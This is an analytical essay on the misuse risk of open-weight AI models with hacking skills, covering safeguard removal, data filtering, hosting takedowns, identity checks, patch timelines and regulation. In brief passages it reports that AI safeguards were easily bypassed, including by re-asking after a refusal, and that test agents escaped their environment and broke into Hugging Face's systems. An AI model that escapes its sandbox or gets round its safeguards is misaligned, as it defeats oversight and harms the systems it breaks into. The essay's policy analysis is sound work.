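Many users don't need to go that far. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, though the man in Addis Ababa had persuaded an older Claude model fairly easily. Government testers also found weak safeguards in Chinese open models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help with exploit development. When DeepSeek V4-Pro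 refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

Filtering the training data is a more promising approach, because a model cannot output information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering therefore hinders novices most, because they do not have the information and would not know which parts of it to trust.

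Hacking would be much harder to filter out. A developer can separate papers about dangerous viruses from most other text, but finding a flaw to attack it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to repair it. GLM-5.3 also improved by practising on tasks rather than by reading about them. Removing that practice would make the model less useful to defenders too, and probably worse at programming.

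Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive further training. While training the model, developers simulate attempts to remove a safeguard and adjust the weights so that those attempts fail. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2024, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues soon showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat this kind of protection. Developers can train only against attacks they think of, while attackers can keep trying for years on a copy of the model that never changes. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

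### Websites that carry the files

Most people find open-weight models through a few websites, above all Hugging Face. The company bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that generates malicious code. Clear violations are subject to immediate action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the clause on a site that tracks such documents.

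The rule is hard to apply to a model without refusals, because such a model is not designed for any particular purpose. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other altered models by the same person stayed up, as did models from other uploaders who also mentioned cyberattacks. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that model. If removal depends on how a model is labelled, uploaders will presumably learn to choose less revealing names.

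The altered copy was online within about six weeks of the weights' release, so Z.ai's refusal training protected the public for less time than that. Removing the file doesn't hinder skilled users, who can make another, but it deprives beginners of a ready-to-download copy, at least until they find a similar one.

Image models provide better evidence of what removal does. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses after it changed its rules in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that many soon appeared on Hugging Face. Those copies still harm the people depicted, but 5,000 is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The rest may be on other sites or on people's own computers, but a particular one would have been much harder to find.

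Hugging Face had done little about image tools by the following summer. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of the nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation. Because these tools run on its site, Hugging Face could add filters to them as any other vendor could, but it can't add filters to files that people have already downloaded.

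### Rented computers and customer checks

A hosting company receives all requests, so it can filter and record them much as a developer does. A company that rents out bare machines normally sees only a customer's payment details and how hard the machines are working. To see more, it would have to inspect the contents of the machines its customers rent, and most businesses would not accept that.

Customer checks are modeled on the rule that banks must establish who a client is before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained very powerful models. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule.

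The reporting part of such a rule would miss nearly everyone discussed here, because running a model takes much less computing than training one. A 2023 presidential order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations as its general threshold for reporting a training run. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, at roughly two operations per parameter, so one token takes about 80 billion operations. Reaching the threshold would take 1.25 quadrillion tokens and cost around $5.5 billion at Z.ai's price, while Epoch AI's successful Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each.

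Identity checks would therefore have to cover small customers, and a low-capacity actor would have to give up anonymity or steal somebody else's account. Nobody has published good evidence on how many misusers this would stop. The closest parallel is the company that cancelled an Islamic State buyer's order because his delivery address did not match his payment account. That check was cheap and routine, and it stopped one order out of many. Identity checks also would not help against people who hijack servers, since the servers' owners would already have passed them.

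### Chips

Governments control AI hardware mainly to slow down rival states. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it later extended the limits to the most powerful gaming cards. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require manufacturers to build location checks into exported chips. These measures may matter a great deal to a laboratory that needs thousands of chips, but they have little effect on someone in Nigeria or Britain who needs one gaming card and can buy it legally.

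The cost of memory restrains individuals more than any law does. KIberblick lists 217 GB as the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3, or about seven RTX 5090 cards. Fitting the model into that space leaves only about 2.3 bits per parameter, well below the point at which models usually get much worse. This barrier needs no enforcement, but authorities can't preserve it, because it shrinks whenever somebody trains a smaller model that is equally capable.

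### When friction matters

A determined expert can get around nearly all of these controls. Whether they are worth having depends on how many people they stop and whether the few who get through can do the work for those who were stopped.

Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model if it took no effort. They first have to remove its refusals, then find a large enough computer, then set the model up. Each step deters 70 per cent of the people who reach it, so 270 finish. If one of the 270 uploads a copy without the refusals, the others can skip the first step, and 900 finish. If one of them runs the model as a service for the others, most of the 10,000 can use it.

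Once one person has removed a model's refusals, anyone can copy the result, but each user still needs memory and maintenance or has to depend on someone who provides them. Controls on accounts, hosting and rented machines are likely to hold up better than safeguards in the model file because they apply to work that continues for as long as the model is used. A criminal who offers the altered model as a service also becomes a control point, as the sellers of EncroChat phones did.

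How much friction helps also depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and fake images do damage in proportion to the number of offenders, so cutting that number from 10,000 to 900 is a large gain. For an attack that could kill thousands, the main worry was always the 270 most capable people, and friction does little to stop them.

Police action against criminal services can slow criminals down, but the services can return within months. In May 2024, Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, disrupted Bumblebee, a program criminals use to install malicious software. It was back by October, and two similar services returned within three and six months. But Uren cites the security firm Proofpoint's finding that criminals lost time rebuilding their tools after such operations, and that sellers became more suspicious of buyers. He compares the work to mowing a lawn because police have to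 keep repeating it.

### How much time defenders get

Delays help only if defenders use the time. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, to 7 April 2026. If GLM-5.3 counts as the open-weight equivalent, those defenders had 143 days before anyone could download a comparable model. Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of those days.

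Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using. Suppose defenders with Mythos Preview find a flaw on day 70, the software's maker publishes a fix on day 100, and half of the computers that are still vulnerable get the fix every 55 days.

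| Event | Date | Days since 7 April 2026 | Vulnerable computers still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 129 | 69% |
| Z.ai publishes the weights | 28 August 2026 | 143 | 58% |
| Similar ability on a gaming card, 6-month lag | 7 October 2026 | 183 | 35% |
| Similar ability on a gaming card, 12-month lag | 7 April 2027 | 365 | 4% |

In this example, the two-week delay protects 11 of every 100 vulnerable computers, which is worthwhile for so short a wait. More than half are still exposed when the weights come out, even though defenders had a head start of nearly five months. The last row is probably too hopeful, because patching slows over time. Verizon found that about 8 per cent of such flaws were still open after a year. Some machines belong to organisations where nobody is responsible for updates.

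The dates are uncertain too. GLM-5.3 may not equal Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The gaming-card rows use Epoch AI's lag for exam-like questions. The earlier of their two dates has already passed, yet the best model that now fits on such a card, Qwen3.8 27B, still scores well below GLM-5.3 on general tests, so even the twelve-month date may be too early.

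The same few months would help much less against a biological threat. No software-style patch exists for a biological virus, and the G7 governments' target of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat remains an ambition. Preparation for biological threats has to start long before anyone knows which model will provide the dangerous help. Companies that make DNA to order can already check what customers request, and a low-capacity group would still have to get its materials from someone else.

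### The rules in Europe, America and China

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for developers of general-purpose models. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, including by fining developers or ordering them to withdraw a model.

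Withdrawal works for a model that a company runs. It could also remove the official copy of published weights and stop law-abiding European hosts from offering the model, but it could not remove copies people already had. The threshold is also a crude guide to misuse, since GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without a new base model.

The United States has mostly encouraged open weights. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but does not forbid them to publish weights.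 By August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to the Axios article *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

China regulates public AI services more than the publication of model weights. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Many of these companies must first pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. They seem to leave a laboratory largely free to decide when to publish weights for the rest of the world, and Z.ai presented its delay as its own choice.

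All three systems place most of their requirements on developers and providers. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is subject mainly to ordinary criminal law against fraud, hacking or abuse, which applies only after the harm and only if police can identify the offender.

### Restrict, open or adapt

The main argument for restricting the release of the most dangerous abilities is that a developer who holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are out. Three days after the GLM-5.3 launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models may carry more risk, though he wants all powerful models tested, including closed ones.

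Both companies sell closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. OpenAI was also poorly placed to complain, because its own test agents had escaped their environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. The more serious objection is that restraint fails if even one capable laboratory publishes its model. Supporters of restriction can answer that very few laboratories can build such a model, and that one whose business depends on open weights has already agreed to wait. Even two weeks had some value in the example above, so a few months would have more.

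Hugging Face's experience is the best argument for open weights. When its staff investigated the July break-in, they asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff turned to Z.ai's open-weights GLM-5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and argues that an open world needs "an open shield". AISI worries about open weights but notes that they let organisations keep their data in-house, prevent suppliers from changing or withdrawing the model, and let safety researchers study the weights directly.

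Defenders also benefit from copying. One person who finds a flaw first and gets it fixed protects everybody who installs the update, just as one person who removes a model's refusals does so for everybody who downloads that copy. Critics reply that trusted access programmes can give defenders the same help without giving it to criminals, but these programmes do not always reach the people who need them. Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, could not get an answer in the middle of an attack, and a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software would have less chance. Still, vendors could fix much of this by vetting people faster, so slow vetting is a weak reason to publish the strongest hacking models.

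A third camp regards the spread as inevitable and wants to use the time before it happens to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues for this in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that the first model with a new ability is expensive to build but later ones get steadily cheaper, so preventing the spread for good would require ever more intrusive control over ordinary computers. She calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments should use it to get ready.

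In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, similarly warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, and called on organisations to prepare. Uren goes further, wanting governments to plan for everyone having a model like Mythos on their desk. He calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

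That seems too strong, because the buffer lasts only while somebody withholds or delays a release. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders their 143 days, and Z.ai's delay added the last fourteen. Toner's argument requires only that nobody can win the battle permanently.

Resilience also offers little to some victims. A hospital can update its software, but a woman whose photographs are online cannot protect herself against someone using a model to make fake nude images of her. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This limits how far an image spreads, but only after somebody has made and posted it.

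Even where a defence exists, the organisations that most need it are often the least able to maintain it. A town council or small clinic may have one part-time technician, so telling it to patch faster will not help much. Software that the supplier updates automatically would serve it better. WhatsApp similarly handled encryption keys for people who would never have managed their own. The organisation would then depend on the supplier, which could cut off the service or make a mistake that affects every customer at once, but its staff would no longer need to know about a flaw for it to be fixed.
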